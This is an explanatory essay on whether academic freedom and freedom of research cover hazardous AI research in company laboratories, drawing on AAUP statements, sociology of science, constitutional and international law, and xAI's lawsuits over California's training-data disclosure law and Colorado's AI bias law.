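# Academic freedom claims and hazardous AI research inside companies

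## What academic freedom protects and how company research differs

Academic freedom is the freedom of scholars to research, publish and teach by their own professional judgement, under standards that their peers set. It developed in universities, where professors choose their own research questions and answer to other scholars for the quality of their work. Companies now do much of the most advanced AI research. They also do some of the most hazardous, meaning research whose conduct or results could seriously harm people outside the laboratory. When governments propose to restrict hazardous research, researchers in companies and universities object on grounds of scientific freedom.

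Suppose a scientist at an AI company has signed a contract that forbids telling outsiders what the laboratory is working on. Managers choose the project, and lawyers read any paper before it leaves the company. The legislature then proposes a safety law that would require the company to test its strongest models for dangerous abilities and report the results to a regulator. The scientist objects that the law would violate the freedom of science. The objection may have some merit, since a badly drafted law can stop useful experiments. But the employer already limits the scientist's research, probably more tightly than the law would, and the scientist has agreed to those limits. Whether the objection holds depends on which freedom the scientist means.

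### From the German university to the AAUP

Medieval universities governed themselves and kept some independence from popes and princes, but an explicit doctrine of academic freedom is much younger. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Academic Freedom*, Levy (2026) traces it to nineteenth-century Germany and to the form Americans gave it in the twentieth century. Germans distinguished *Lehrfreiheit*, the freedom of the teacher, from *Lernfreiheit*, the freedom of the student. Civil-service status also protected German professors. American professors lacked this protection and, according to the reference entry *Academic Freedom and Tenure*, have had to rely on their own organisations.

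Between 1890 and 1915, American college presidents dismissed a number of professors, many of whom had done doctoral work in Germany, according to the encyclopedia.com entry *Academic Freedom*. The dismissals gave scholars reason to organise, and in 1915 a group of them founded the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), with the philosopher John Dewey as its first president. Its committee on academic freedom received eleven complaints within the year.

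The AAUP's *1915 Declaration of Principles on Academic Freedom and Academic Tenure* (1915) distinguishes proprietary institutions from ordinary universities. Its example of a proprietary institution is a school that a manufacturer endows to teach the merits of a protective tariff. The trustees may insist on that doctrine, provided they do not present the school as a place of free inquiry. An ordinary university appeals to the public for support, so its trustees hold it in trust for the public and have no moral right to bind a professor's reason. The declaration therefore describes professors as "appointees, but not in any proper sense the employees" of the trustees, and compares them to federal judges, whom a president appoints but does not instruct.

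This freedom came with duties. The committee wanted professors to have no financial motive for holding or expressing a conclusion, and it protected only conclusions that a scholar had reached by competent, patient and sincere inquiry. Other academics would decide when someone had fallen short and would administer any discipline, so the committee was claiming freedom for the profession more than for the individual. It wrote surprisingly little about research. It listed freedom of inquiry first among the elements of academic freedom, then set it aside because it thought hardly anyone threatened it, whereas professors did get into trouble for their teaching and public speech.

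The AAUP's *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure* (1940), a joint text with the Association of American Colleges, covers research in one sentence: teachers have full freedom to do research and publish the results as long as they perform their other academic duties adequately, but they should do research for money only under an understanding with the institution. The statement pairs this freedom with tenure, a permanent post after at most seven years of probation, because scholars have little freedom in practice if their institution can dismiss them at will. A note defines "teacher" to include investigators at academic institutions who do no teaching. The statement does not cover researchers employed by companies.

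Levy finds broad agreement today that academic freedom, at its core, means university scholars research and teach by their professional judgement, subject to their discipline's standards of method but to no orthodoxy about conclusions. Academic freedom resembles freedom of speech but does not derive from it. An astronomer who decides that the Earth is flat may say so in any park, but an astronomy department may still refuse to hire that astronomer, and academic freedom protects the department's right to make that judgement. Academic freedom also protects scholars from the institution that employs them, which free speech often does not.

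Freedom of research is a right to scientific inquiry that is broader than academic freedom. It appears in some constitutions and human rights texts and may cover people outside universities. The AAUP's statements do not settle the legal question of whether it protects company scientists.

### The norms of academic and industrial science

While the AAUP wrote rules for institutions, the American sociologist Robert Merton inferred what scientists expect of one another from what they praise and condemn. *The Normative Structure of Science* (Merton, 1942) named four norms. Universalism means judging a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it. "Communism", in the sense of common ownership, means that findings belong to the community and the discoverer keeps only the recognition. Disinterestedness means that science as an institution holds scientists to the truth, whatever their private motives.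 Organised scepticism means suspending judgement until someone has examined the evidence and the logic.

Merton called secrecy the antithesis of common ownership. His example was Henry Cavendish, who kept important discoveries to himself. Later readers admired Cavendish but found his silence a little selfish. Merton also saw that common ownership conflicts with commerce. A patent lets its owner use an invention or stop everyone from using it, and an American court had held in 1897 that inventors may withhold their knowledge from the public altogether.

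Merton's account of disinterestedness bears most directly on companies. He argued that scientific fraud was rare because fellow experts can and do test results, so cheating seldom succeeds, and not because scientists are more honest than other people. If he was right, that safeguard is missing wherever outsiders cannot test the results. A company that announces what its model can do but withholds the model, the data and the evaluation code is asking for the trust that scientists earned by having their work checked.

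In a passage reproduced in the essay *Post-Academic Science* (2009), the physicist John Ziman described industrial science as Proprietary, Local, Authoritarian, Commissioned and Expert (PLACE). The company owns the knowledge and need not publish it. Its researchers work on local technical problems more than on general understanding. They answer to managers and take commissions with practical goals, and the company values them as expert problem-solvers more than for their creativity. Ziman contrasted PLACE with CUDOS (communalism, universalism, disinterestedness, originality, scepticism), a reworking of Merton's list that adds originality. The acronyms also refer to the rewards for good work, which are kudos in academia and a place in industry.

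Ziman admitted that the scheme was simplified. According to Aberdein's 2003 review of his book *Real Science*, also titled *Real Science*, Ziman concluded that PLACE now drives university science as much as CUDOS does. He called the hybrid "post-academic". Aberdein adds that Ziman argued from long experience as a scientist and administrator, without case studies, so the size of the shift is hard to judge.

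Companies do not always fit the scheme either. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting the structure of proteins. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, note that this problem had frustrated biochemists for half a century, so it was hardly a local technical one. A researcher's employer is therefore a poor test of whether they are doing academic science, and their working arrangements are a better one.

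### Inside a company laboratory

A company decides what its laboratory works on and releases. Employment contracts commonly give the employer ownership of whatever a researcher discovers or writes on the job. In *Who owns a scientist's mind*, published in Physics Today, Douglas O'Reagan describes how industrial scientists lost their once unquestioned ownership of their ideas.

The law protects some of the company's commercially valuable information as trade secrets. According to O'Reagan, the information must have demonstrable value and must not already be public or common knowledge in the industry. The company must also be able to show a court that it made a good-faith effort at secrecy, for example by limiting access to certain areas or training employees in what they may reveal. At an AI company, the recipe for a training run (the data, their proportions and the settings) might qualify.

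As a side effect of the good-faith condition, a company that lets its researchers talk freely about a method may be unable to sue when one of them takes it to a rival. Managers who would gladly allow a paper to be published therefore have a legal reason to be strict.

Organisations often use nondisclosure agreements to show the effort at secrecy that trade secret law requires. An employee who signs one promises not to reveal the organisation's confidential information, and the promise often outlasts the job. It can cover much that would not count as a trade secret, such as an unflattering test result. Someone who breaks it risks dismissal and a lawsuit. A non-disparagement agreement instead forbids criticism of the organisation, even criticism that uses no confidential information.

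A company researcher who wants to publish usually has to pass publication review, in which managers and lawyers read the draft before it goes to a journal. They may approve it, ask for cuts, delay it until a patent application is filed, or refuse. They may check whether the paper is sound, as journal reviewers do, but they also consider whether publishing it suits the company. An author who disagrees with their decision has no outside body to appeal to.

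AI companies also often pay researchers partly in equity, meaning shares or options that typically become theirs over several years. A finding that the company's main model is unsafe can then reduce the researcher's own wealth, and so can a law that slows the model's release. The 1915 committee wanted scholars to be free of this kind of inducement. Professors also consult and found companies, so the contrast is easy to exaggerate, and the 1940 clause on research for money shows that the AAUP knew this.

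### Industry's share of the research and the turn to secrecy

All this matters more because companies do much of the work. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), uses a list of notable models that the research group Epoch AI selects for technical advance, historical significance or citations. Industry produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, or 91.6 percent. Academia produced one, and collaborations between industry and academia produced five. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together produced 42. The count covers only selected models, so a university group that finds a flaw in a company's system or proves a theorem about training adds nothing to it. The count is probably still a fair guide to who builds frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability of their time.

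Hiring is less one-sided. In the United States and Canada, 288 new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2024 and 145 took jobs in academia, according to Stanford HAI. Industry's share of those who went into industry, academia or government was 65 percent, down from a peak of 77 percent in 2022. In 2022 industry hired 280 and academia 79, so almost all the growth since then has been in academia. Universities are short of money and computers more than of young researchers. Chesterman and Loy note that the US government allocated 1.5 billion dollars to non-defence academic AI research in 2021, about as much as Google spent on DeepMind alone.

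Company laboratories used to be more open. Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, contributed to at least nine Nobel Prizes, and Chesterman and Loy observe that such company work was almost always done with academic partners. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, for anyone to copy. According to Stanford HAI, developers released the training code for about as many notable models as they withheld it for in 2020, but by 2023 they withheld it for most. In 2025 they withheld it for 80 of the 95 notable models and made it open source for 4. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Google has tightened its rules on what staff may publish, and Meta, which long championed open release, now keeps its leading models closed. A commentary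 from Fudan University on the AI Index reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on what they disclose, fell from 58 to 40.

These companies moved away from open science, the practice of sharing papers, data, code and methods so that anyone can check and reuse them. Open weights, the release of a model's trained parameters for anyone to download, is more limited because it often leaves out the training data or code. Chesterman and Loy call it "open-washing" when a release looks transparent but the company withholds the training data or the evaluation pipeline.

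Secrecy is sometimes the responsible choice, for example when a laboratory finds a way to make a model better at designing pathogens. But whatever the laboratory's motive, other scientists can't scrutinize a result it withholds, and Merton's account of honest science depends on that scrutiny.

### Four conditions and three directions

The AAUP's statements and Merton's norms together suggest four conditions against which to test a claim to academic freedom.

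- Choice of question. A professor who decides to study how chatbots mislead voters has it. An engineer whose manager assigns a benchmark score to raise does not.
- Freedom to publish. A university researcher can post a failed replication without asking anyone. A company researcher who needs a vice-president's approval cannot.
- Openness to checking by others. A team that releases data and code with its paper gives a stranger the chance to find the mistake. A company that releases only the score does not.
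- Judgement by peers instead of an employer. In a university, a committee of professors assesses a colleague's work for tenure. In a company, the manager who decides on a promotion may also be responsible for the product that the research criticises.

People can meet these conditions in part. A company scientist who is free to publish safety research may meet more of them than a professor on a confidential contract. A claim that fails all four may still contain a good argument against a law, such as one about its cost or vagueness, but that argument does not depend on academic freedom.

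It also matters who asserts academic freedom against whom. A researcher may assert it against an employer, as when a company scientist wants to publish a paper that managers have said to withdraw. That is close to the dispute the AAUP had in mind, except that the workplace has no tenure or faculty committee. A company or a profession may assert it against the state, as when developers and professors tell a legislature that mandatory safety tests would stifle research. An outsider may assert it against a company, for instance when a university team wants to test a model for dangerous behaviour but the terms of use forbid it.

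A company can invoke free inquiry against a regulator while refusing outside scientists the access they need to check its results. A scientist who resists the state's limits on research but accepts an employer's secrecy contract is in a milder version of the same position. People may reasonably accept limits by contract that they would resist as law, so this need not be hypocrisy. But that defense relies on freedom of contract, and the AAUP's committee wrote in 1915 to free professors from the terms on which trustees employed them.

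## Can academic freedom cover a company laboratory?

Scientists often invoke the freedom of research without saying why research should be free. The philosopher Torsten Wilholt, in *Forschungsfreiheit* (2012), thinks the debate has stalled because neither side pays enough attention to the reasons for that freedom. One side regards it as a non-negotiable condition of the search for truth, and the other suspects it is an ideology that helps scientists escape their responsibility to society. The reasons also matter for deciding whether the freedom covers companies, since a privilege should extend to a new group only if the reasons for it apply there too.

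### Truth-seeking by peers

John Dewey gave an early American defence of academic freedom in a 1902 essay, thirteen years before he became the AAUP's first president. Scholars in a university investigate truth, check facts critically and teach what they find, and Dewey thought that anyone who restricts this work attacks the university itself. He made an exception, as the AAUP's declaration later did, for institutions that exist to spread a fixed doctrine, such as a church college.

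A company laboratory resembles the church college in that its owner has a purpose and pays the staff to serve it. But many company scientists look for the truth about how their models behave, if only because a product built on false findings works badly, so Dewey's test of purpose doesn't clearly exclude them.

In *Democracy, Expertise, and Academic Freedom* (2012), the legal scholar Robert Post starts from the conflict that the flat-earth astronomer illustrates. Free speech law mostly forbids the state to judge which opinions are good, but expert knowledge depends on such judgments. Post concludes that academic freedom protects the disciplines whose members make these judgments, and protects individual scholars as members of a discipline. The public benefits because citizens need reliable knowledge to take part in politics competently.

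Company scientists can judge one another's work harshly, sometimes more harshly than journal reviewers do. But specialists outside the company cannot take part, and a manager may overrule the specialists inside. On Post's account, each piece of company research must therefore qualify for protection separately. When a company team submits a paper to a conference along with its data and code, it puts the work before the discipline, so Post's reason for protecting scholarship applies to that paper. The reason does not apply to the same team's unpublished product work.

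### The division of scientific labour

Another defence is that researchers need freedom if science, a collective effort, is to organise itself efficiently. Wilholt (2010) calls this the epistemological argument in *Scientific freedom*. The chemist Michael Polanyi illustrated it in 1962 with a group of helpers who have to complete a giant jigsaw puzzle quickly. If each works alone on a separate copy, the group gains nothing, and no director could foresee where every piece will go. The helpers do best when they work in sight of one another, so that each can respond to the pieces the others have just placed.

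The philosopher Philip Kitcher put part of this idea into a mathematical model in 1990. Say that $N$ researchers can attack a problem by method A or method B, and that $n$ of them choose A. Let $p_A(n)$ be the chance that A succeeds with $n$ people on it and $p_B(N-n)$ the chance that B succeeds with the rest. If the two outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one method works is

$$1-(1-p_A(n))(1-p_B(N-n)).$$

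Suppose ten researchers can choose between two methods for solving a problem. Method A has a 60 percent chance of success if all ten work on it and 55 percent if seven do, while method B has a 30 percent chance if three do. (The numbers are only for illustration.) Moving three researchers from A to B raises the community's chance of solving the problem from 60 to 68.5 percent. Kitcher argued that ambition can produce this better split, because someone who wants credit may prefer the less promising method if fewer rivals are working on it.

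Competing companies can also try different approaches, which is a fair argument for extending academic freedom to them. But managers assign the work inside each company, and companies that sell similar products tend to use similar methods. Secrecy is a bigger problem. Polanyi compared scientists to helpers assembling a jigsaw puzzle, who have to see the pieces that others have placed. A company that hides its failed experiments leaves its rivals to repeat them.

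The efficiency argument also protects less than people sometimes assume. It holds that officials know too little about which topics will pay off to assign scientists to them. A law that requires a developer to test a finished model for dangerous abilities doesn't assign anybody to a topic. A ban on a whole method would, so the argument has real force there, whether the laboratory belongs to a university or a company.

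### Self-government and the right to research

Wilholt also reconstructs a political argument that scientists should produce knowledge independently of the major political powers, because citizens rely on that knowledge when they form political preferences. If a ministry could adjust the findings on air pollution, voters would be judging its record using evidence it controlled.

A large AI company lobbies legislatures, supplies governments and sells a product through which many people now learn about public affairs, so citizens need knowledge about it that it does not control. The political argument for academic freedom therefore strongly supports a university team that studies the company's models, and a company scientist who wants to publish an unwelcome result. It gives the company itself much less support, although a government that punished a laboratory for embarrassing findings would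 violate the principle no matter who owned the laboratory.

Some scientists make a simpler claim, that they have an individual right to do research. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), Kitcher traced the value of free inquiry to a more basic freedom, that of people to work out and pursue their own idea of a good life. If a line of research predictably damages that freedom for others, especially people who are already badly off, researchers cannot defend it by appealing to the same freedom. Kitcher thought scientists had a duty to refrain from such research, but he did not call for a state ban, which he thought would probably backfire. He also proposed that a society should judge its research agenda against what well-informed citizens would choose after hearing one another's needs. An agenda that results from professors each choosing their own projects does not automatically meet that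 standard, and neither does a company's product plan.

The political theorists Mark Brown and David Guston prefer a republican view of rights, in which a right is a claim to membership in a political community, to the liberal view that a right shields a person from interference. On their view, all citizens have a general right to inquire, but whether it covers a particular kind of research depends partly on how that research contributes to democracy. In *Cosa significa avere un diritto alla ricerca?*, Brown adds that a right to research may protect scientists from public interference without showing that any given project is worth doing. He thinks public deliberation about which research deserves support can strengthen claims to scientific freedom.

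Critics could reply that Brown and Guston's position makes freedom depend on usefulness, and that research that looks useful needs protection least. This worry is serious because majorities do dislike some true findings, but it applies most strongly to publishing and arguing. Their position is more persuasive for expensive or hazardous experiments, where the researcher asks other people to pay or bear the risk.

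### The scientist's claim and the company's claim

The best case for extending academic freedom to companies starts from the fact that a correct result is equally correct whoever paid for it. William Gosset devised one of the most widely used tests in statistics while working for the Guinness brewery, and published it in 1908 under the name "Student" because of the company's rules on publication. Company scientists often trained in the same doctoral programmes as professors, and many move between companies and universities. If they lost academic freedom whenever they left a university, it would look like a privilege reserved for university staff.

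The case for extending academic freedom to company laboratories is stronger today because AI research is so concentrated. Only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so a rule that stops companies from running an experiment may stop everyone from running it. Professors would still be free to run it but could not afford to, and the public would lose the knowledge.

But company scientists mostly need protection from their employers. In the early 1980s Victor DeNoble, a researcher at the tobacco company Philip Morris, found that rats would press a lever to give themselves nicotine. A journal accepted his paper on the finding, but the company made him withdraw it. The company closed his laboratory in 1984, and a confidentiality agreement kept him from discussing the work until Congress took it up ten years later. No government censored DeNoble, so if academic freedom had covered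 him, it would have limited what Philip Morris could do.

The case against extending academic freedom to company laboratories is that society lets scholars run their own affairs because they show one another their work and correct one another's mistakes. A company that keeps its results secret and directs its staff offers neither this openness nor this mutual correction. If it wants the state to treat its laboratory as a self-governing scientific body, it would first have to give its scientists the freedom it claims on their behalf. Few companies would agree to this, and with good reason, since a business that could not tell its staff what to work on would struggle to make anything.

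The same argument applies to universities when they accept confidential contracts, so the project and the person making the claim matter more than the type of employer. Most of the classic reasons for academic freedom support a company scientist who wants to publish a safety finding over a manager's objection, but few of them support a manager who cites free inquiry to a legislature.

### Expression and conduct

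Even a scholar who meets every condition has more freedom of expression than of conduct. Expression means stating or publishing ideas and findings, while conduct means doing the experiment, which in AI includes training or running a model. For example, a chemist may write that the treaty against chemical weapons is a mistake, but it is a crime to make nerve gas to support the argument.

One reply is that scientists can't publish findings they were never free to make, so a state that controls experiments also controls what scientists can say. Journalists have made a similar argument about gathering news. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the US Supreme Court agreed that newsgathering has some constitutional protection but required reporters to testify before grand juries like other citizens. A reporter who breaks into an office to get a story is still guilty of burglary. By analogy, an experiment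 could have some protection because it leads to knowledge, but the experimenter would still have to obey general safety laws.

The state's reason for a restriction matters. If legislators forbid a study because they fear what people would conclude from it, they are suppressing ideas, even though the ban applies to conduct. A ban on testing chatbots for bias against the governing party would be an example. Requiring sealed rooms because a virus might escape has nothing to do with anyone's conclusions, and the same is true of requiring AI developers to secure a dangerous model against theft.

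Computer code is harder to classify because people can both read it and run it. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged American export rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, sided with him in 1999 and treated source code as expression. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government then relaxed the rules and the court never decided it. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that the First Amendment, the free speech clause of the US Constitution, protects source code, but it told the trial court to consider what the code does as well. A model's weights are further from ordinary speech than source code is, because researchers can learn from these billions of numbers by experimenting on them, but people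 don't read them to follow an argument.

The philosopher Stefan Gosepath sets two limits on scientific freedom in a text published by Freie Universität Berlin. The research must really aim at the truth, and that aim does not justify every means of reaching it. Marketing presented as science would violate the first limit. An honest experiment that endangers the neighbours may respect the first limit and still violate the second.

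### Safety rules that universities accept

Universities have worked under this distinction for decades. An American professor who wants to run a federally funded experiment on people generally needs approval from an institutional review board, a committee that checks the risks and the consent procedure. Congress set up the system in 1974 after journalists revealed that government doctors in Tuskegee, Alabama, had left Black men with syphilis untreated for forty years to study the disease. A physicist who uses radioactive material needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or a state agency. Biologists who hold the most dangerous pathogens must register with the government and pass a security check.

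Governments enforce these rules against universities and their researchers. In 2006, a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in a university laboratory, and the university failed to report it. Federal officials suspended all the university's work on the listed pathogens the next year, and it paid a million dollars in 2008. In California, prosecutors charged a UCLA chemistry professor with felonies after a research assistant died from burns suffered in his laboratory. He settled the case in 2014 by accepting conditions that included community service. Nobody could seriously have argued that academic freedom exempted either laboratory from the safety rules.

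A closer parallel to the AI debate is the dispute over recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for this work, and scientists disagreed about whether it could create a new disease. The city council stopped the riskier experiments for several months while a board of ordinary residents heard evidence. In 1977 it let the work go ahead under an ordinance stricter than the federal guidelines. Some scientists resented amateurs judging their work. The city later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, so the episode at least shows that local safety rules need not ruin a field.

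Scholars object to some of these rules. The legal scholar Philip Hamburger has attacked review boards as a licensing system for speech, because they can make a historian or sociologist seek permission just to ask adults questions. The AAUP took that complaint seriously and recommended exempting interviews, surveys and similar low-risk work with adults. Revised federal rules, which took effect in 2018 and 2019, no longer cover oral history and journalism. The critics won a narrower rule for harmless research, but hazardous trials still need approval. AI researchers could object on similar grounds to a safety law that covers small, harmless models.

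Companies sometimes face fewer safety rules than universities do. The federal guidelines on recombinant DNA bind institutions that take money from the National Institutes of Health for recombinant DNA research, but they are voluntary for a privately funded company. An AI company that asks for the freedom of a university laboratory might therefore be asking for more oversight than it has now.

### Freedom of research in German, European and international law

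The law on freedom of research often covers more than the philosophy of academic freedom does. Kinzelbach notes in *The Freedom of Science and Academic Freedom* that neither freedom is absolute, but that states may generally limit them only by law, for example to protect other people's rights or national security.

Germany gives research unusually strong protection. Article 5(3) of its constitution, the Basic Law, declares that art and scholarship, research and teaching are free. Unlike the clause on free speech, it contains no general provision allowing limits, so the state can restrict research only to protect something else of constitutional rank, such as life, health or property. In a 1973 judgment on university governance, the Federal Constitutional Court defined science as any serious, planned attempt to find the truth, and held that the right belongs to everyone who does scientific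 work or wants to. Most German commentators therefore think it covers industrial research. They disagree about whether it covers scientists who follow an employer's instructions, and research that a company never intends to publish. The court also described research as the search for new knowledge by methods that others can check, which is difficult to reconcile with permanent secrecy.

Germany's strong right to scientific freedom did not prevent strict safety rules. The state government of Saxony-Anhalt challenged the country's Genetic Engineering Act, which requires a partly public register of sites where genetically modified organisms are released or grown. The Act also makes growers liable if their material spreads into a neighbour's crop and spoils its sale. The state government argued, among other things, that the register would help vandals find research fields. On 24 November 2010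 the Constitutional Court upheld the rules, though it accepted that they interfered with scientific freedom. The judges reasoned that genetic changes may be impossible to reverse and that science had not settled their long-term effects. They held that the legislature could act on that risk without first proving that the organisms were dangerous.

A German court would not automatically apply that reasoning to AI. The judges relied partly on a constitutional duty to protect the natural foundations of life, and a company could argue that software is easier to recall than pollen. Still, the ruling weakens the argument that a constitutional right to research obliges the state to wait for proof of harm.

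The right to academic freedom protects researchers primarily from the state. German courts can consider constitutional values when they interpret a private contract, but a company scientist who has agreed to confidentiality starts from a weak position. The constitutional lawyer Hillgruber (2021), in *Wissenschaftsfreiheit*, sees the main danger in a scientific community that too often submits voluntarily to goals foreign to science and accepts unsuitable funding criteria. Scientists have to remedy this themselves, since no court can order them to be independent.

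Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the arts and scientific research from constraint, and a separate sentence requires states and EU institutions to respect academic freedom. Because the two are worded separately, one can argue that scientific research includes company research while academic freedom concerns universities. A company can also rely on Article 16, the freedom to conduct a business. Under the Charter, a law can limit any of these freedoms if it leaves the essence of the right intact and is proportionate to a legitimate aim. Legislators may also give researchers more protection than the Charter requires, as they did with the research exemption in the EU's AI Act.

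UNESCO's Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers, which its member states adopted in November 2017, covers researchers whatever the legal status of their employer. It is not binding, but it comes closer than any other international text to giving company staff academic freedom. Under the Recommendation, researchers should be free to pursue and defend the truth as they see it, and to speak openly about the ethical, social and ecological value of a project. If the work threatens human welfare or has both civilian and military uses, they should be able to withdraw on grounds of conscience and report their concerns. A company that adopted these terms would have to rewrite many of its contracts.

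Parties to the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, the binding treaty in this area, undertake to respect the freedom "indispensable for scientific research" and to recognise everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff, in *What could a human right to participate in science be?* (2026), observes that enjoying benefits is, put crudely, a consumer's right and not a producer's. On that reading, the benefits clause entitles the public to safe and useful science but does not entitle laboratories to produce it as they please.

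The UN committee that oversees the Covenant interpreted these provisions more broadly in General Comment 25 (2020). The comment counts public participation in science among the benefits, and says researchers' freedom includes independence from undue influence, a say in the aims and methods of research, cooperation with other researchers, and sharing data with policymakers and, where possible, the public. It also endorses precaution when research may cause unacceptable harm and full scientific certainty is lacking. A company could therefore cite the comment to defend its researchers' independence, and a regulator could cite it to support data sharing and precaution.

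### The First Amendment

American law gives companies more support for claiming academic freedom. In *Keyishian v. Board of Regents* (1967), the Supreme Court called academic freedom a special concern of the First Amendment when it ruled for university staff who had refused to certify that they were not Communists. But the court has never squarely decided whether there is a constitutional right to conduct research (Weinstein 2009, *Democracy, Individual Rights and the Regulation of Science*), and there is little case law on the right to communicate the results. Weinstein argues that judges should first ask whether a restriction truly involves a fundamental individual right.

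The First Amendment restrains the government, not private employers. A company can therefore invoke it against a disclosure law, but a scientist whom the company forbids to publish cannot invoke it against the company. Researchers' freedom to speak about their own work depends mostly on contracts and whistleblower statutes. This asymmetry complicates any attempt to treat the First Amendment as academic freedom for company laboratories.

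Much then depends on how closely judges examine a law. They usually apply strict scrutiny when a law compels someone to say something specific. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and Lawfare notes that laws rarely survive this test. Laws on commercial speech, roughly the information businesses give about what they sell, normally get intermediate scrutiny. The government then needs a substantial interest and a law that directly advances it without going further than necessary. For purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures, judges may apply an even more lenient test from *Zauderer*, a 1985 case on lawyers' advertising.

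### xAI's suit against California

A lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's company behind the Grok chatbot, depends on this choice. The company, now called SpaceXAI, sued California on 29 December 2025 over Assembly Bill 2013, a law that took effect three days later. The law requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a high-level summary of the data used to develop them. The summary must address twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, whether they include copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer used synthetic data.

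xAI pleads secrecy and speech together. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), its lawyers describe the sources, sizes and cleaning methods of its datasets as trade secrets. All employees sign confidentiality terms, and company policy treats every part of model development as non-public. Staff see only the datasets they need, and only for as long as they need them. The lawyers conclude that forced disclosure would take the company's property without compensation. They also argue that the law compels xAI to speak, since the First Amendment protects a choice to stay silent about facts as well as opinions, and that terms such as "dataset" are too vague.

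A company can claim without contradiction that information is its property and that the state may not compel it to speak. The speech argument has a respectable precedent in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), where the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that required social media companies to report on how they moderate content. xAI compares the dataset summaries to those reports. California answers that a summary of training data is factual information about a product, more like a label than an opinion about what counts as hate speech.

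The plea is weak as a claim about science, though. xAI argues that ordinary consumers cannot judge a model from its datasets and that only people with technical expertise, by which it means competitors, could use the information. But independent scientists have that expertise too. In the same motion, xAI says that its models have consistently topped performance benchmarks. If the benchmark questions were in the training data, however, a high score may show only that the model has memorised the answers. A group of AI researchers and organisations raised this problem, known as benchmark contamination, in a brief for the appeal. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports that they told the court nobody can meaningfully assess a generative model without basic information about its training data.

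California's law would not fully solve the problem, because a high-level summary may name broad sources without showing whether they include a particular test. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, similarly, a summary might give an illustrator a source and a date range to investigate, but that the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. The requirement is modest enough that other leading developers have accepted it. OpenAI has posted a summary, and *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), from CAIDP, a policy group that opposes xAI in the case, lists Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies working to comply.

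On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people decide whether to use or rely on a model. He applied intermediate scrutiny and said it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the information. He also found nothing in the law suggesting that California wanted to change what Grok says.

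Bernal found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win on the speech claim, but he did not declare the law constitutional. He saw "a distinct possibility" that the company would eventually win, since evidence might show that the summaries do little for consumers or demand more than necessary. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint that xAI relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. The company could not easily avoid this, because a specific example of the harm might have revealed what it wanted to keep secret.

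While the California case was under way, xAI made a much grander claim against Colorado. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in April against the state's law on discrimination by AI systems, xAI accuses Colorado of forcing it to abandon its "disinterested pursuit of truth". The phrase resembles Merton's language, but Merton relied on testing by fellow experts as a safeguard, while xAI was arguing in California that it need not publish even a summary of its data.

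The Colorado complaint also treats making a model as expression. xAI says it exercises editorial judgement when it selects training data, writes standing instructions for the model and limits its answers, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations*. The argument has some merit, because a state that ordered a chatbot to praise its governor would be interfering with speech. xAI says Colorado wants to impose its own views on diversity. But if every choice in training were protected expression, the line between expression and conduct would disappear for AI, and a company could bring a speech claim against almost any safety rule. No judge has ruled on the theory in that case. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked* reports that xAI and Colorado's attorney general agreed in April to postpone both enforcement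 and the injunction request. Legislators have since rewritten the law, and EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* gives its effective date as 1 January 2027.

In California, xAI appealed. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief supporting the disclosure law from an organisation that exists to defend the First Amendment. Its lawyers argue that judges should be lenient towards laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products. Post has long argued, similarly, that the Constitution protects commercial speech mainly for the sake of its listeners, so a rule that gives them more facts usually serves that purpose.

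The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, a reasonable question because the law's list of topics is open-ended. According to Popular AI, the court had not published a decision by 28 November. The trial court has paused its proceedings, but developers must still post their summaries.

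The judges could reject the injunction on narrow grounds and leave the larger dispute for trial. If they instead apply strict scrutiny, the ruling could affect much more than training data disclosures. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that lawyers on California's side fear it could threaten the safety disclosures that California, New York and Illinois require of frontier developers. Those lawyers expect xAI to lose, but they warn that even intermediate scrutiny would give companies a firmer basis for suing and for delaying new laws.

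## Google's control over what its AI researchers publish

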